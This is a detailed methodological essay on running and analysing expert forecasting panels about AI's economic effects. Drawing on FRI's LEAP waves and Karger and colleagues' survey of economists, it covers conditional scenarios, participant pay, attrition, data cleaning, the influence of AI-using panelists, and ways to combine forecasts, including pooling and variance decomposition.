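Respondents gave the probability that each scenario would be the one an expert panel chose most often in 2030. This avoids the problem with LEAP's original approach, which asked for vote shares and reported them as probabilities, but it still mixes beliefs about AI with beliefs about the panel. The instructions also quoted LEAP's preliminary results, including an average of 22.3% for rapid progress, which may have influenced the answers. The economists' average for rapid progress was still well below that, at 14.0%, with 47.4% for moderate progress and 38.6% for slow. The other groups' averages for rapid progress ranged from 12.6% among superforecasters to 18.1% among the public.

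Respondents then forecast each economic outcome four times, once taking everything into account and once for each of the three scenarios, assuming it had happened. The table gives the economists' median forecasts. Productivity here means total factor productivity, or how much the economy produces from a given amount of labor and capital. Labor force participation is the share of people aged 16 and over who have a job or are looking for one. The growth figures are yearly averages over the five years before each date.

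| Outcome | Baseline | 2030, overall | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, overall | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Productivity growth | 1.0% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 1.5% | 2.5% |
| Labor force participation | 62.6% | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| Wealth share of richest 10% | 71.2% | 73.2% | 75.0% | 75.0% | 80.0% |

The economists' overall growth forecasts look surprisingly ordinary, given that they saw a 61% chance of moderate or rapid AI progress. In their rationales, they pointed out that electricity and personal computers took decades to raise productivity. They also mentioned aging populations, trade wars, and shortages of energy and chips.

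But the economists' 2.5% growth forecast is higher than eight of the nine government, international and private forecasts that Karger and colleagues compared it with. Those eight range from 1.9% to 2.1%. For the slow scenario, the economists forecast 2.0%. They seem to think that growth would weaken without much AI progress, and that the progress they expect will roughly offset that weakening.

The rapid-scenario forecasts are large but have precedents. US growth averaged about 4% a year from 1951 to 1973, and the richest tenth held 80% of wealth in the late 1930s. The economists' rapid-scenario forecast implies an economy 25% larger in 2050 than their overall forecast does. AI experts expected faster growth in the rapid scenario, at an annual rate of 5.3% by 2050, but no group's median came near the 30% that some writers on AI have discussed.

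These medians don't show how uncertain the economists were. For 2050 in the rapid scenario, the median economist gave a 10% chance of growth below 1% and a 10% chance of growth above 7%. When Karger and colleagues combined the economists' full distributions, the result gave about a 14% chance that fewer than 45% of adults would be in the labor force.

Karger and colleagues suggest that respondents may have relied too much on the historical data, which the survey displayed prominently. That seems quite possible, because a graph of growth that has stayed between 0% and 6% for decades makes 15% growth look absurd, even to someone who has just read about robots that can do almost any job.

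### Separating two kinds of disagreement

Conditional forecasts can show whether people disagree about AI or about economics. To get an overall forecast, multiply each scenario's probability by the growth expected in it, then add the results. With the economists' figures for 2030:

0.386 × 2.0% + 0.474 × 2.6% + 0.140 × 3.3% = 2.47%

That is very close to the 2.5% they gave directly. The two figures needn't match exactly, because the probabilities are averages across economists and the growth figures are medians. They should match for a single forecaster who gives averages throughout. Karger and colleagues ran checks of this kind and invited people with inconsistent forecasts to revise them. The revisions changed the group results only slightly.

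Now take three invented forecasters.

| Forecaster | Chance of slow / moderate / rapid | Growth if slow / moderate / rapid | Overall growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% / 50% / 10% | 2.0% / 2.5% / 3.5% | 2.40% |
| Bea | 10% / 50% / 40% | 2.0% / 2.5% / 3.5% | 2.85% |
| Cal | 40% / 50% / 10% | 2.0% / 2.5% / 8.0% | 2.85% |

Bea thinks rapid AI progress is likely and will have a modest effect on growth, while Cal thinks it is unlikely but would transform the economy. They give the same overall forecast, so a survey that asked only for that forecast would miss their disagreement. Ann and Bea disagree only about AI, and evidence about what AI can do might bring their forecasts closer. Ann and Cal already agree about AI, so to settle their argument they need evidence about how fast companies adopt new technology and what happens to output when they do.

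Tom Cunningham, who reviewed forecasts of AI and growth in 2025, concluded that people mostly disagree about AI itself. Karger and colleagues found the opposite among their economists. Of the total variation in forecasts of growth to 2030, 16.1% came from disagreement about growth within a given scenario and only 0.3% from disagreement about which scenario would happen. The rest came from each economist's own uncertainty. For labor force participation in 2050, disagreement within scenarios accounted for 39.7% of the variation.

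The economists disagreed about AI, despite the 0.3% figure. A quarter of them gave rapid progress a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Their disagreement had little effect on their growth forecasts because most of them expected growth to be only about a percentage point higher in the rapid scenario than in the slow one. The same disagreement would have mattered far more among people who expected rapid AI to bring 20% growth.

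The scenarios are also broad, so two economists may both assume "rapid" progress but have different AI capabilities in mind. Some of their apparent disagreement about economics may be disagreement about robotics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this but think the effect was small, because most respondents whose rationales departed from the scenario descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics.

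### How LEAP's answers compared

FRI gave LEAP's panelists a shorter version of the survey between February 9 and March 2, 2026, and 231 experts, about 55 superforecasters and 706 members of the public answered. The table compares median forecasts, and those in the last four rows assume rapid progress.

| Forecast | Economists, original survey | Economists, LEAP | Computer scientists, LEAP |
|---|---|---|---|
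| Chance of rapid progress | 10% | 20% | 15% |
| GDP growth to 2030, overall | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.0% |
| GDP growth to 2030 | 3.3% | 3.0% | 5.0% |
| GDP growth to 2050 | 3.5% | 4.0% | 5.5% |
| Labor force participation, 2050 | 55% | 55% | 50% |
| Wealth share of richest 10%, 2050 | 80% | 80% | 84.7% |

LEAP's economists thought rapid progress was twice as likely, but their overall growth forecast was the same. These results are largely compatible. If growth is 2.0% in the slow scenario and 3.3% in the rapid one, moving ten percentage points of probability from slow to rapid adds only 0.13 percentage points to the overall forecast.

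The higher chance of rapid progress may reflect the later date or differences between the samples. Most of the original answers could predate the LEAP wave by up to four months. Surveying the same economists twice would have distinguished between these explanations.

The computer scientists gave rapid progress a lower chance than LEAP's economists did but expected it to have much larger economic effects. They may better understand what the resulting systems could do, or they may overestimate how quickly companies change. The difference could also be partly chance, because the comparison involves only 51 computer scientists and 54 economists.

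### Why a conditional forecast is not a causal estimate

Worlds with rapid AI progress may differ from other worlds in ways that AI didn't cause, so the difference between the rapid and slow forecasts may not measure the effect of AI alone.

Suppose a forecaster sees an 80% chance of stable trade and a 20% chance of a trade war. She expects growth of 2.5% with stable trade and 0.5% in a trade war, and believes AI will have no effect on growth. But a trade war would cut off the supply of chips, so she puts the chance of rapid AI progress at 20% with stable trade and 5% in a trade war.

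If she learns that AI progress was rapid, her probability of stable trade rises to 0.16/0.17, or 94%, and her growth forecast becomes 2.38%. If she learns that it wasn't, the probability is 0.64/0.83, or 77%, and her forecast is 2.04%. The gap of 0.34 percentage points is entirely due to the difference in the probability of a trade war.

Karger and colleagues estimate AI's effect on work by subtracting the economists' forecast for one scenario from their forecast for another. The economists expect labor force participation in 2050 to be 59.2% in the slow scenario and 55.0% in the rapid one. Applied to about 270 million people, that difference of 4.2 percentage points gives roughly 11 million, which the paper rounds down to 10 million "lost jobs". Karger and colleagues warn in a footnote that the two worlds may differ in more than AI, so the gap isn't a cleanly identified causal effect. The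 warning deserves more prominence, because they attribute the 10 million to AI in the abstract without it. "Lost jobs" is also imprecise, since people who retire early because their investments have done well leave the labor force too.

An organizer who wants a causal judgment has to ask for one. Karger and colleagues asked respondents to judge the effects of six policies, considering each in isolation and ignoring the conditions that might lead a government to adopt it. The median economist thought a universal basic income of $1,000 a month would lower labor force participation in 2030 by two percentage points. A similar question about AI could ask respondents to hold trade, immigration and government policy fixed and change only what AI can do. That is harder to imagine, and the answers can't be checked against later statistics.

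### Forecasts that nobody can score

At most one of the three scenarios will best match 2030. If it is the moderate one, nobody will learn what growth would have been in the rapid one, so the forecasts for the rapid scenario can't be scored. Governments probably want those forecasts most, but they are also the least likely to be tested. On average, the economists gave an 86% chance that the rapid-scenario forecasts will go unscored.

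Panelists who realize that their forecasts for an unlikely scenario will probably never be scored have little reason to work hard on them, even if the organizer pays for accuracy. If the scenario does happen, the outcome is a single number. Growth of 3.3% after rapid AI progress would match the median economist's forecast, but it wouldn't show that she was right about AI's contribution.

An organizer can improve the odds by choosing conditions that will resolve soon and have a reasonable chance of going either way. She can also add ordinary short-term questions on the same subjects. Karger and colleagues asked about US unemployment and inflation in March 2026, growth in GDP and labor productivity over the year to the end of 2026, and the leading AI company's annual recurring revenue at the end of that year. Scoring the answers will show who forecasts the economy well a year ahead, but they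 may be no better than others at forecasting an economy with much more capable AI.

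## Running the monthly survey

FRI runs LEAP's waves on Quorum, an online survey platform that gives each question background information, historical data, resolution criteria and an explanation of quantile forecasts. For the question on driverless taxis, for example, Murphy and colleagues explained which vehicles count and named Waymo as the only company then offering such rides in the US. They estimated that these rides made up 0.27% of ride-hailing trips and showed the arithmetic (about 36,000 Waymo rides a day divided by 13.6 million trips in total).

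The panelist enters her forecast by dragging values on a chart of the historical series or by typing numbers into boxes. For the taxi question, she enters three quantiles for each of two years. She then explains her reasoning in plain text. For a short time after FRI releases a wave, she can change her answers, and FRI analyzes only the final ones.

The platform recorded a median of 44 minutes per survey for experts, or about seven minutes for each of six questions. In that time, an expert has to read the background, settle on up to nine numbers and write a rationale. The median is slightly longer than FRI had told experts to expect, and the real overrun was probably larger, because the timer stops whenever a panelist leaves the page, even to research the question.

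### How long to keep a wave open

The Forecasting Research Institute gave panelists about four weeks for some of the early waves and about three for more recent ones.

| Wave | Subject | Open | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | AI for science | August 18 to September 15, 2025 | 28 |
| 4 | AI research and development | November 20 to December 20, 2025 | 30 |
| 6 | Economic effects | February 9 to March 2, 2026 | 21 |
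| 8 | Timelines | April 20 to May 11, 2026 | 21 |
| 9 | Major risks | May 19 to June 10, 2026 | 22 |
| 10 | Benefits | June 16 to July 7, 2026 | 21 |

By summer 2026, FRI was opening a new wave about a week after closing the last one. From the second wave to the tenth, a new wave began every 38 days on average, or nearly ten a year. A monthly schedule leaves little time to read one wave's answers before writing the next wave's questions. FRI published its report on the second wave eight weeks after that wave closed.

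A long survey window suits busy experts, but news can arrive while it's open. In the eighth wave, panelists forecast the longest software task that an AI model would complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, as measured by METR. When the survey opened, the record was 1.5 hours. Three days before it closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. The Forecasting Research Institute reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours among experts and 3 hours among the public, so the new record had already passed the public's median forecast for the end of the year. Some panelists answered before this news and some may have answered after it, and an organizer who saves the time of every answer can at least separate the two groups.

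Short-range questions need a shorter window. In *Chimeric forecasting* (2022), McAndrew, Codi and colleagues describe monthly COVID-19 surveys that they ran on two forecasting platforms in 2021. Forecasters had about ten days to answer and could revise as often as they liked until the survey closed. The main questions were about cases and deaths two or three weeks ahead, so a four-week window would still have been open when some of the answers were in the news. Karger and colleagues kept their one-off survey of economic forecasts open for four and a half months, which is too long for a monthly panel.

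### Paying people to take part

FRI offers experts $2,000 and superforecasters $1,000 for completing all 12 surveys in a year, prorated if they complete fewer. Members of the public get $8 a survey. Based on median completion times in the first three waves, hourly pay differs greatly between the groups.

| Group | Pay per survey | Median time | Implied hourly pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | $166.67 | 44 minutes | $227 |
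| Superforecasters | $83.33 | 90 minutes | $56 |
| Public | $8.00 | 29 minutes | $17 |

These rates are too high to the extent that the timer missed work done away from the survey page. FRI's own figure for the public is $13.71 an hour, which implies 35 minutes per survey.

Superforecasters spend about twice as long on the survey as experts do and are paid about half as much. FRI probably doesn't need to pay them more, since 60 of the 67 it invited joined. A flat fee doesn't reward people for spending longer on a question, so the extra effort has to come from interest in the subject or from FRI's prizes for accuracy and good rationales.

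At these rates, paying participants for the second wave would have cost about $59,000, with 78% going to the 277 experts. Ten such waves a year would cost about $590,000, excluding prizes, staff and software.

The Social Science Prediction Platform's *About the Forecasting Panel* describes a stricter arrangement, in which panelists earn $200 for each six-month period only if they complete forecasts for at least 80% of the projects that researchers post on the platform. If researchers post 20 projects, a panelist must complete 16, which works out to $12.50 per project. The organizers email panelists who are about to fall short, and they may disqualify anyone who isn't seriously engaging with the surveys.

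Paying this way gives panelists a strong but uneven incentive to keep going. Someone who has done 15 surveys earns $200 for the sixteenth and nothing for the seventeenth. Someone who has already missed five can't earn anything more until the next period. The threshold may also tempt people to rush through several surveys near the end of the period. LEAP pays the same fee every month, so an expert who skips August loses $167 but has the same incentive to answer in September.

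A panel that wants complete records could combine per-wave pay with a completion bonus. For example, it could pay experts $140 per wave, plus $320 if they complete at least 10 of the 12 waves. An expert who completes all 12 would still earn $2,000 for the year.

### Collecting rationales

Experts' rationales averaged 92 words in the first three waves, and a quarter of them were over 100 words. Superforecasters wrote more, with 47% of their rationales over 100 words and 23% over 200. FRI awards prizes for the best rationales in each wave, using both people and language models as judges. It keeps the scoring criteria secret to make them harder to game, but this also means that panelists who want to write something useful have to guess what FRI is looking for.

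Rationales also show how panelists understood a question. On the Millennium Prize question, the Forecasting Research Institute found that panelists with high forecasts tended to count any meaningful speedup of human research as "substantial assistance", while those with low forecasts tended to use a stricter test. Panelists split the same way over which drugs count as "AI-discovered". Some of the disagreement on both questions therefore came from how panelists interpreted the wording rather than from what they expected of AI.

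FRI could have caught some of this while the survey was still open. If an organizer reads the first 20 or 30 rationales within a few days of launch, she can send everyone a clarification and ask the early respondents to check their answers. She will have to keep both versions of those answers, since the revised ones respond to a slightly different question.

### Checking the data

FRI makes three checks on the forecasts themselves.

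First, each number must be possible for its unit, so a percentage of the whole population must be between 0 and 100. FRI changes any answer outside the range to the nearest limit. The platform should reject such answers when panelists submit them, but people can sometimes edit an answer after the platform has checked it.

Moving an out-of-range number to the nearest limit isn't always the best fix. If a panelist leaves the decimal point out of 12.5%, she enters 125, and FRI's rule changes it to 100%. One such error hardly affects a median, but it can noticeably shift the average of a small group. It would be better to ask her what she meant, and to drop the answer if she doesn't reply.

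Second, quantiles must be in the right order. If a panelist's 25% point is higher than her median, FRI removes her forecast for that question. An answer of 20, 20 and 20 passes the check, even though the panelist is either claiming near-certainty or not trying.

Third, FRI adjusts answers that make no sense for the particular question. The record score on FrontierMath can't fall, for example, so FRI raised any forecast below the 19% baseline to 19%. The adjusted number is possible, but someone who forecasts 10% has probably misread the question, and their other answers to it may be wrong too. For the employment index, FRI capped forecasts at an increase of 4,000%. This cap is so loose that it will stop only extreme typing errors, since growth of that size would turn the index's 4.2 million blue-collar jobs into about 171 million, roughly the entire US labor force.

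Together, these checks changed or removed fewer than 1% of forecasts.

FRI also screens out participants who put in little effort. After the third wave, it excluded anyone who both averaged under 15 minutes per survey and wrote rationales averaging fewer than ten words. This removed two experts (0.5%) and 35 members of the public (2.5%).

Removing panelists for speed alone would have excluded some who should have stayed. Panelists who waive questions because they have inside information finish early, and they may be among the best informed on the panel. Others may look fast because they research and draft in another window while the timer is stopped. A short rationale isn't enough reason to remove someone either, since an economist might think for half an hour and then write "same as my published estimate."

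The combined rule is lenient, though, and it uses averages across all the surveys a person completed. Someone who spends 35 minutes on the first survey and six minutes on each of the next two averages almost 16 minutes, so FRI would keep all her answers however little she wrote. Applying the same two conditions to each survey separately would catch the ones she rushed through and wrote little in.

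### Who drops out

Murphy and colleagues report that expert completions fell by 23% from the first wave to the second and by 4% from the second to the third. These percentages don't fit FRI's other figures. The second wave had 277 experts, so a 23% fall would mean about 360 in the first. But only 339 experts completed any of the first three surveys, so the number can't have fallen by more than about 18% between the first two waves.

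Declines in participation going into the third wave ranged from 1.7% among economists to 7.2% among policy researchers, or about 5% for all experts. Including the superforecasters and the public brings the overall decline to 4% and makes a 23% fall from the first wave possible, so the two published percentages probably describe the whole panel. Either way, most of the early losses came after the first survey, once people knew how much work it was.

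Participation fell more slowly in later waves. Between the second and sixth waves, the number of experts fell by 17% to 231, superforecasters went from 58 to about 55, and the public group shrank by 31%, from 1,022 to 706. Of the experts and superforecasters who completed the eighth wave, 264 had also completed the first. At most 399 people from those two groups took part in the first wave, so at least 66% of them were still answering about nine months later. That's good retention for a demanding survey of busy people, though those who stay may have different views from those who leave.

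### A fixed or a rotating panel

FRI keeps its panelists for as long as they are willing to answer, whereas the Federal Reserve Bank of New York's monthly Survey of Consumer Expectations replaces each household after about a year.

Rotation limits how much taking part changes people. A household that has reported its inflation forecast eleven times may have started paying more attention to prices than its neighbors do, or it may have settled into a routine. *HouseholdBench* (Huang, Ferreras Garrucho and colleagues, 2026) used the New York Fed's data to test whether language models could predict households' answers. On four sets of probability questions, 26.9% of the answers exactly repeated what the same household had reported before. Some of those households may not have changed their minds, but others may have been giving their usual number without rethinking it. LEAP's panelists are less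 likely to do this because FRI plans to repeat questions only once a year.

That yearly gap is also a reason not to copy the New York Fed's schedule. The Fed's households answer the same questions every month, which produces a useful record within a year. An expert who joined LEAP for twelve months would answer each yearly question only once, so FRI could not see whether her forecasts changed. A rotating panel with yearly questions has to keep people for at least two years, and preferably three.

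Replacing experts also takes a lot of recruiting. About 7% of the people on FRI's lists took part, so replacing 277 experts every year would take nearly 4,000 invitations each year, about as many as there are names on FRI's enlarged list. Within two years, FRI would be inviting people who had already refused or served.

A completely fixed panel becomes dated because a list drawn up in 2025 won't include someone who finishes a PhD in 2026 and leads an important lab team in 2028. For AI experts, it is probably best to keep everyone who wants to stay and add a new group each year under the original selection rules. FRI already allows for people who join late.

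An organizer can also compare new members' forecasts with veterans' to check whether membership changes how people forecast. If the two groups answer the same question differently, either taking part has changed the veterans or the groups differed to begin with. With only 60 newcomers, the organizer could detect only a large difference. A much better test is possible with the public, since 500 new people cost $4,000 a wave.

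### Baselines, starting values and question order

Organizers can change people's forecasts by presenting a question differently, even if its wording stays the same. The work-hours question is an example of how a baseline may do this. Murphy and colleagues don't describe any randomized tests of baselines, starting values or question order in LEAP. FRI's clearest experimental result on presentation comes from the 2022 survey, conducted outside the panel, in which people gave far lower extinction risks when they answered in odds than in percentages.

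Starting values matter most on a chart that people can drag. If the handle for 2030 starts at today's level, someone in a hurry may move it only a little. McAndrew and colleagues used two other designs. On Metaculus, forecasters started with a bell-shaped curve, moved or stretched it with a slider, and could add as many as four more curves. On Good Judgment Open, they assigned probabilities to several ranges of values and couldn't submit until the probabilities totaled 100%.

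The first design may hold people near the initial curve, and the second may lead them to spread their probability too evenly across the ranges. Suppose the ranges for a percentage are 0–10, 10–20, 20–30, 30–40 and 40–100. A forecaster who has no idea of the answer and gives each range 20% has put an 80% chance on a value below 40. If the ranges were 0–60, 60–70, 70–80, 80–90 and 90–100, by doing the same she would put an 80% chance on a value above 60. A chart that stays empty until the panelist types her first number avoids both problems, but it takes her a little more work.

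The effects of question order are harder to control in a panel that repeats questions. In LEAP's first wave, the Technological Richter Scale question shared a survey with questions on mathematics, taxis and jobs. When FRI repeated it in the eighth wave, the other questions were about human-level AI and when rapid progress might arrive. Thinking about those subjects may have raised some of the answers. The experts' average rose by only 0.20 of a level, so even a small effect would matter. Putting the repeated question first each time would remove much of the problem, although people would still know the wave's theme.

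The same concern applies to scenarios. In the ninth wave, panelists forecast the chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than 10% of humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) reports that the median expert's answer for 2100 was 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid. Panelists who answer both versions in one sitting can see that the organizers expect different numbers, and may exaggerate the gap. FRI could test this by giving half the panel only the slow scenario and the other half only the rapid one, then comparing the gap between the halves with the gap among people who answered both.

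### Showing panelists other people's forecasts

Both platforms that McAndrew and colleagues used showed forecasters the group's current consensus as soon as they answered a question, and then let them revise. Delphi studies include this step by design, with the organizers sending each expert an anonymous summary of the others' answers and asking for another round. Seeing the others' answers can correct mistakes, because someone whose answer is ten times everyone else's will check whether she misread the units.

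Feedback has a drawback for a panel like LEAP, which is meant to measure disagreement, because it can shrink disagreement without anyone learning anything. If every expert in LEAP's first three waves had moved halfway toward the group average and stayed equally unsure, the share of variation due to disagreement would have fallen from 51% to about 21%, and a reader would think the experts had nearly reached agreement.

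Extra rounds also take time. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* mentions long time frames and expert drop-out as traditional weaknesses of Delphi studies, and describes a newer version supported by generative AI. FRI would struggle to fit a second round into a monthly survey that already takes experts longer than promised.

Debate takes even longer and may not change much. The XPT rewarded participants for persuasive arguments, but its experts and superforecasters still ended far apart on the risk of human extinction. An organizer who wants to try feedback or debate should first collect everyone's independent forecast and keep it alongside the revised one. FRI's practice of analyzing only final answers works as long as panelists don't see one another's forecasts before they finish.

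### Panelists who use AI

Panelists can now get a forecast from an AI system faster than they can write their own. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that AI systems held five of the top ten places in the Metaculus Cup by August 2026. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* describes a test of one such system, made by the company FutureSearch. In five minutes, the system estimated a 7% chance that the rate of US respiratory infections would halve by 2040 and gave four reasons.

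A panelist who pastes in answers like that would easily pass LEAP's effort checks, which FRI chose when writing a long explanation still took some effort. She might spend only ten minutes on the survey page, but her rationales would be far longer than ten words.

Using AI to find data or check arithmetic probably improves panelists' forecasts. Copying an AI's probabilities is a problem even if they're accurate, because the panel exists to find out what experts think. Copying also makes panelists' errors more alike. If the errors of 60 economists have a correlation of 0.1, their average is about as reliable as that of nine economists whose errors are independent. Copied answers may be weakest on questions about scenarios, which LEAP uses heavily. Astral Codex Ten reports that when FRI tested AI systems around late 2025, they did significantly worse on conditional forecasts than on ordinary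 questions.

Asking panelists in every wave whether they used AI for research, writing or the forecast itself makes more sense than banning it. A ban would be hard to enforce and would mostly affect honest panelists. Asking for the forecast before the rationale, and recording when panelists enter each, would also help a little. If those who relied on AI for their forecasts answer differently from the rest, the organizer can report the two groups separately.

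## Combining forecasts and following changes over time

When a wave closes, FRI has a few hundred answers to each question, but most readers will see only one number. How FRI combines the answers determines what that number means and whether readers can sensibly compare it with next year's.

### Medians and means

Most of LEAP's published figures are medians. FRI weights its experts, so the median is the answer at which the running total of the weights reaches half.

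One extreme forecast usually changes the median much less than the mean. If five panelists forecast 10, 15, 20, 25 and 30, the median and the mean are both 20. If the last panelist types 300 instead of 30 by mistake, the mean jumps to 74 and the median stays at 20.

A median ignores how extreme the minority's forecasts are. Suppose 80% of experts give a catastrophe a 1% chance and the other 20% give it a 50% chance. The median is 1% and the mean is 10.8%. A policymaker who can't tell which experts are right should probably plan for a risk nearer the mean, so it makes sense to publish both figures for questions about rare disasters.

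Medians also fail when each panelist divides 100% among several options. Here are three invented panelists.

| | Slow progress | Moderate progress | Rapid progress | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panelist A | 70% | 20% | 10% | 100% |
| Panelist B | 20% | 70% | 10% | 100% |
| Panelist C | 10% | 20% | 70% | 100% |
| Median | 20% | 20% | 10% | 50% |
| Mean | 33.3% | 36.7% | 30% | 100% |

The medians add up to only 50%, whereas the means always add up to 100% if each expert's answers do. Murphy and colleagues give this as their reason for reporting means for two of LEAP's early questions, on progress scenarios and the Technological Richter Scale. The choice made only a small difference to the scenario results. The mean forecast was that 23% of the panel would choose "rapid", and the median was 20%.

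Arithmetic on medians can also mislead, so it is safer to do the calculation for each panelist and then take the median. Suppose three panelists put the risk of an AI catastrophe at 1%, 4% and 9%, and the risk of a catastrophe from any cause at 2%, 40% and 10%. Their individual forecasts imply that AI accounts for 50%, 10% and 90% of the total risk, with a median of 50%. Dividing the median AI risk (4%) by the median total risk (10%) gives 40% instead. The Forecasting Research Institute calculated each expert's share first in the ninth wave, and found that the median expert attributed 67% of this century's catastrophic risk to AI if AI progress is rapid, and roughly 30% if it is slow.

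Comparing two medians can also make groups look further apart than they are. The median expert expected driverless taxis to provide 20% of US ride-hailing trips in 2030, and the median member of the public expected 12%. Murphy and colleagues measure the overlap between the groups with Cliff's delta, which pairs every expert with every member of the public. It is the share of pairs in which the expert's forecast is higher, minus the share in which it is lower. For the taxi question it is 0.26, so if there were no ties, the expert's forecast would be higher in 63% of pairs and lower in 37%. By the same calculation, across all the comparable forecasts, the expert would expect more progress in 58% of pairs and the member of the public in 42%.

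### The pooled distribution

The median expert's forecast of 18% for AI-assisted work hours in 2030 doesn't show how widely the experts' opinions range. To show that range, FRI combines all the experts' individual distributions into one pooled distribution. A computer repeatedly picks an expert at random, with heavier-weighted experts more likely to be picked, and draws a value from that expert's distribution. Thousands of these values form the pooled distribution.

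Pooling the experts' distributions is quite different from averaging their quantiles. If two experts have bell-shaped forecasts centered on 10 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 5, averaging their quantiles gives a single bell curve centered on 20, with a 68% chance of a value between 15 and 25. The pooled distribution has two humps and puts only a 16% chance on that range. Neither expert thinks 20 is likely, so the pooled distribution describes their beliefs more faithfully.

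Murphy and colleagues give three ranges for the work-hours question in 2030.

| Range | What it covers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Middle half of the experts' median forecasts | Disagreement about the best guess | 9% to 30% |
| Median 25% point to median 75% point | A typical expert's own uncertainty | 9% to 28% |
| Middle half of the pooled distribution | Disagreement and uncertainty together | 7.3% to 34.6% |

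The pooled range is the widest because only it includes both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement among experts. A journalist who wrote that experts expect "between 9% and 28%" would have left out the disagreement.

### Fitting a curve to three numbers

A panelist gives only three quantiles, so FRI has to fill in the rest of her distribution. It uses a beta curve if the quantity has both a minimum and a maximum, as a percentage does, and a gamma curve if it has only one limit, like an amount of money. Each curve has two adjustable numbers, and a computer searches for the pair that makes this sum as small as possible:

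(Q(25%) − q₂₅)² + (Q(50%) − q₅₀)² + (Q(75%) − q₇₅)²

Here q₂₅, q₅₀ and q₇₅ are the panelist's answers, and Q gives the curve's values at the same percentiles. The curve has only two adjustable numbers to match three answers, so the fit is usually close but not exact.

However, very different curves can fit the same answers. For example, a panelist's forecasts for private AI investment in 2030 might match the experts' medians of $175 billion, $260 billion and $400 billion. For this panelist, the table compares a gamma curve with a lognormal curve, another common choice for amounts of money. All figures are in billions of dollars.

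| Point | Panelist's answer | Gamma curve | Lognormal curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 175 | 173 | 172 |
| 50% | 260 | 267 | 260 |
| 75% | 400 | 392 | 392 |
| 95% | Not asked | 630 | 709 |
| 99% | Not asked | 841 | 1,075 |

Both curves come within $8 billion of all three of the panelist's answers. But the gamma curve gives about a 0.3% chance that investment will exceed $1 trillion, and the lognormal gives 1.4%, nearly five times as much. We can't tell from her answers which curve is closer to her view. Murphy and colleagues warn that this may make their results less reliable in the tails.

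Asking experts for more extreme quantiles helps capture long tails. In the tenth wave, the Forecasting Research Institute reported that the median expert's 90th percentile for economic growth in advanced economies in 2050 was 10%, assuming rapid AI progress. The central forecast was 5%. A curve fitted to the middle half of an expert's distribution might well have missed a tail that long.

### Why pooling can spoil good forecasts

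Even if every panelist is well calibrated, the combined forecast may not be. Suppose an event happens half the time, and two forecasters each have a separate source of evidence that is right 80% of the time. Each says 80% when her evidence points to the event and 20% when it doesn't, so each is perfectly calibrated.

When both forecasters say 80%, their average is also 80%, but because their sources are independent, the event happens 0.64/(0.64 + 0.04), or 94%, of the time. The average is too low because it leaves out the extra evidence from their agreement. If both had read the same source, 80% would have been right. LEAP's panelists share some of their information, such as the background material FRI supplies, so their case falls between these two.

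Pooled distributions for quantities have the same fault and tend to be too wide. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge this, citing a 2010 paper by Roopesh Ranjan and Tilmann Gneiting, and say that pooling isn't necessarily the most accurate way to combine forecasts. The extra width may help if panelists are overconfident and their ranges are too narrow, though there's no reason to expect pooling to add exactly the right amount.

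An organizer who mainly wants accuracy can correct the combined forecast using the panel's record. If events that the panel gave a 30% chance have happened only 15% of the time, she can adjust similar forecasts downward. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) gives both raw expert medians and calibrated expert forecasts for six events. Publishing both is good practice because readers can see what the experts believe as well as an adjusted estimate of what will happen.

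The organizer can also be more selective about whose forecasts she combines. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares teams of AI forecasting bots with ten professional forecasters, on a scale where zero means the two sides did equally well and negative scores mean the bots did worse. The ten best bots combined scored −0.26 points per question, and all 274 combined scored −12.08, so adding weak forecasters can make a combined forecast much worse. But if FRI kept only LEAP's ten most accurate experts, the result would no longer describe what economists or computer scientists think, which is much of the reason for having the panel. Their combined forecast would work better as a supplement to the full panel's. The organizer would also have to choose the ten using earlier questions, because anyone can pick the most accurate forecasters once the answers are known.

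### Separating uncertainty from disagreement

A pooled distribution can be wide because each expert is unsure or because confident experts disagree. The law of total variance separates these two sources of spread.

Let wᵢ be the weight of expert i, with all the weights adding up to 1. Her distribution has mean μᵢ and variance σᵢ². The pooled mean, M, is the weighted average of the experts' means. For a value X from her distribution, the distance to the pooled mean has two parts:

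X − M = (X − μᵢ) + (μᵢ − M)

Squaring both sides gives:

(X − M)² = (X − μᵢ)² + 2(X − μᵢ)(μᵢ − M) + (μᵢ − M)²

Within one expert's distribution, X − μᵢ averages zero, so the middle term disappears. The first term averages σᵢ², and the last is the same for every X. Taking the weighted average over all the experts leaves:

Total variance = Σ wᵢσᵢ² + Σ wᵢ(μᵢ − M)²

The first sum is the uncertainty within experts and the second is the disagreement between them.

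If two equally weighted experts give forecasts with means of 10 and 30, each with a standard deviation of 5, the average variance within their forecasts is 25. The pooled mean is 20, and each expert's mean is 10 away from it, so the variance between them is 100. The total variance is 125, of which 20% comes from the experts' own uncertainty and 80% from their disagreement.

LEAP's overall split of 49% uncertainty and 51% disagreement comes from applying this formula to the first three waves. On the work-hours question, the split varied with the forecast date. The pooled standard deviation was 5.7 percentage points for 2025, 13 for 2027 and 22 for 2030, while the share due to uncertainty fell from 65% for 2025 to 53% for 2030. When these shares are converted back into standard deviations, experts' uncertainty rose from about 4.6 points to 16, and their disagreement grew even faster, from about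 3.4 to 15.

Uncertainty accounted for only 37% of the variation among the public. This could be a sign of overconfidence, since we might expect people who know less about a subject to give wider ranges. For driverless taxis in 2030, the public's median 25th and 75th percentile forecasts were 5% and 20%, compared with 8% and 35% for the experts. But the public also expected fewer driverless trips, and people tend to give narrower ranges around smaller numbers. Scoring the forecasts should show whether the public's ranges were too narrow.

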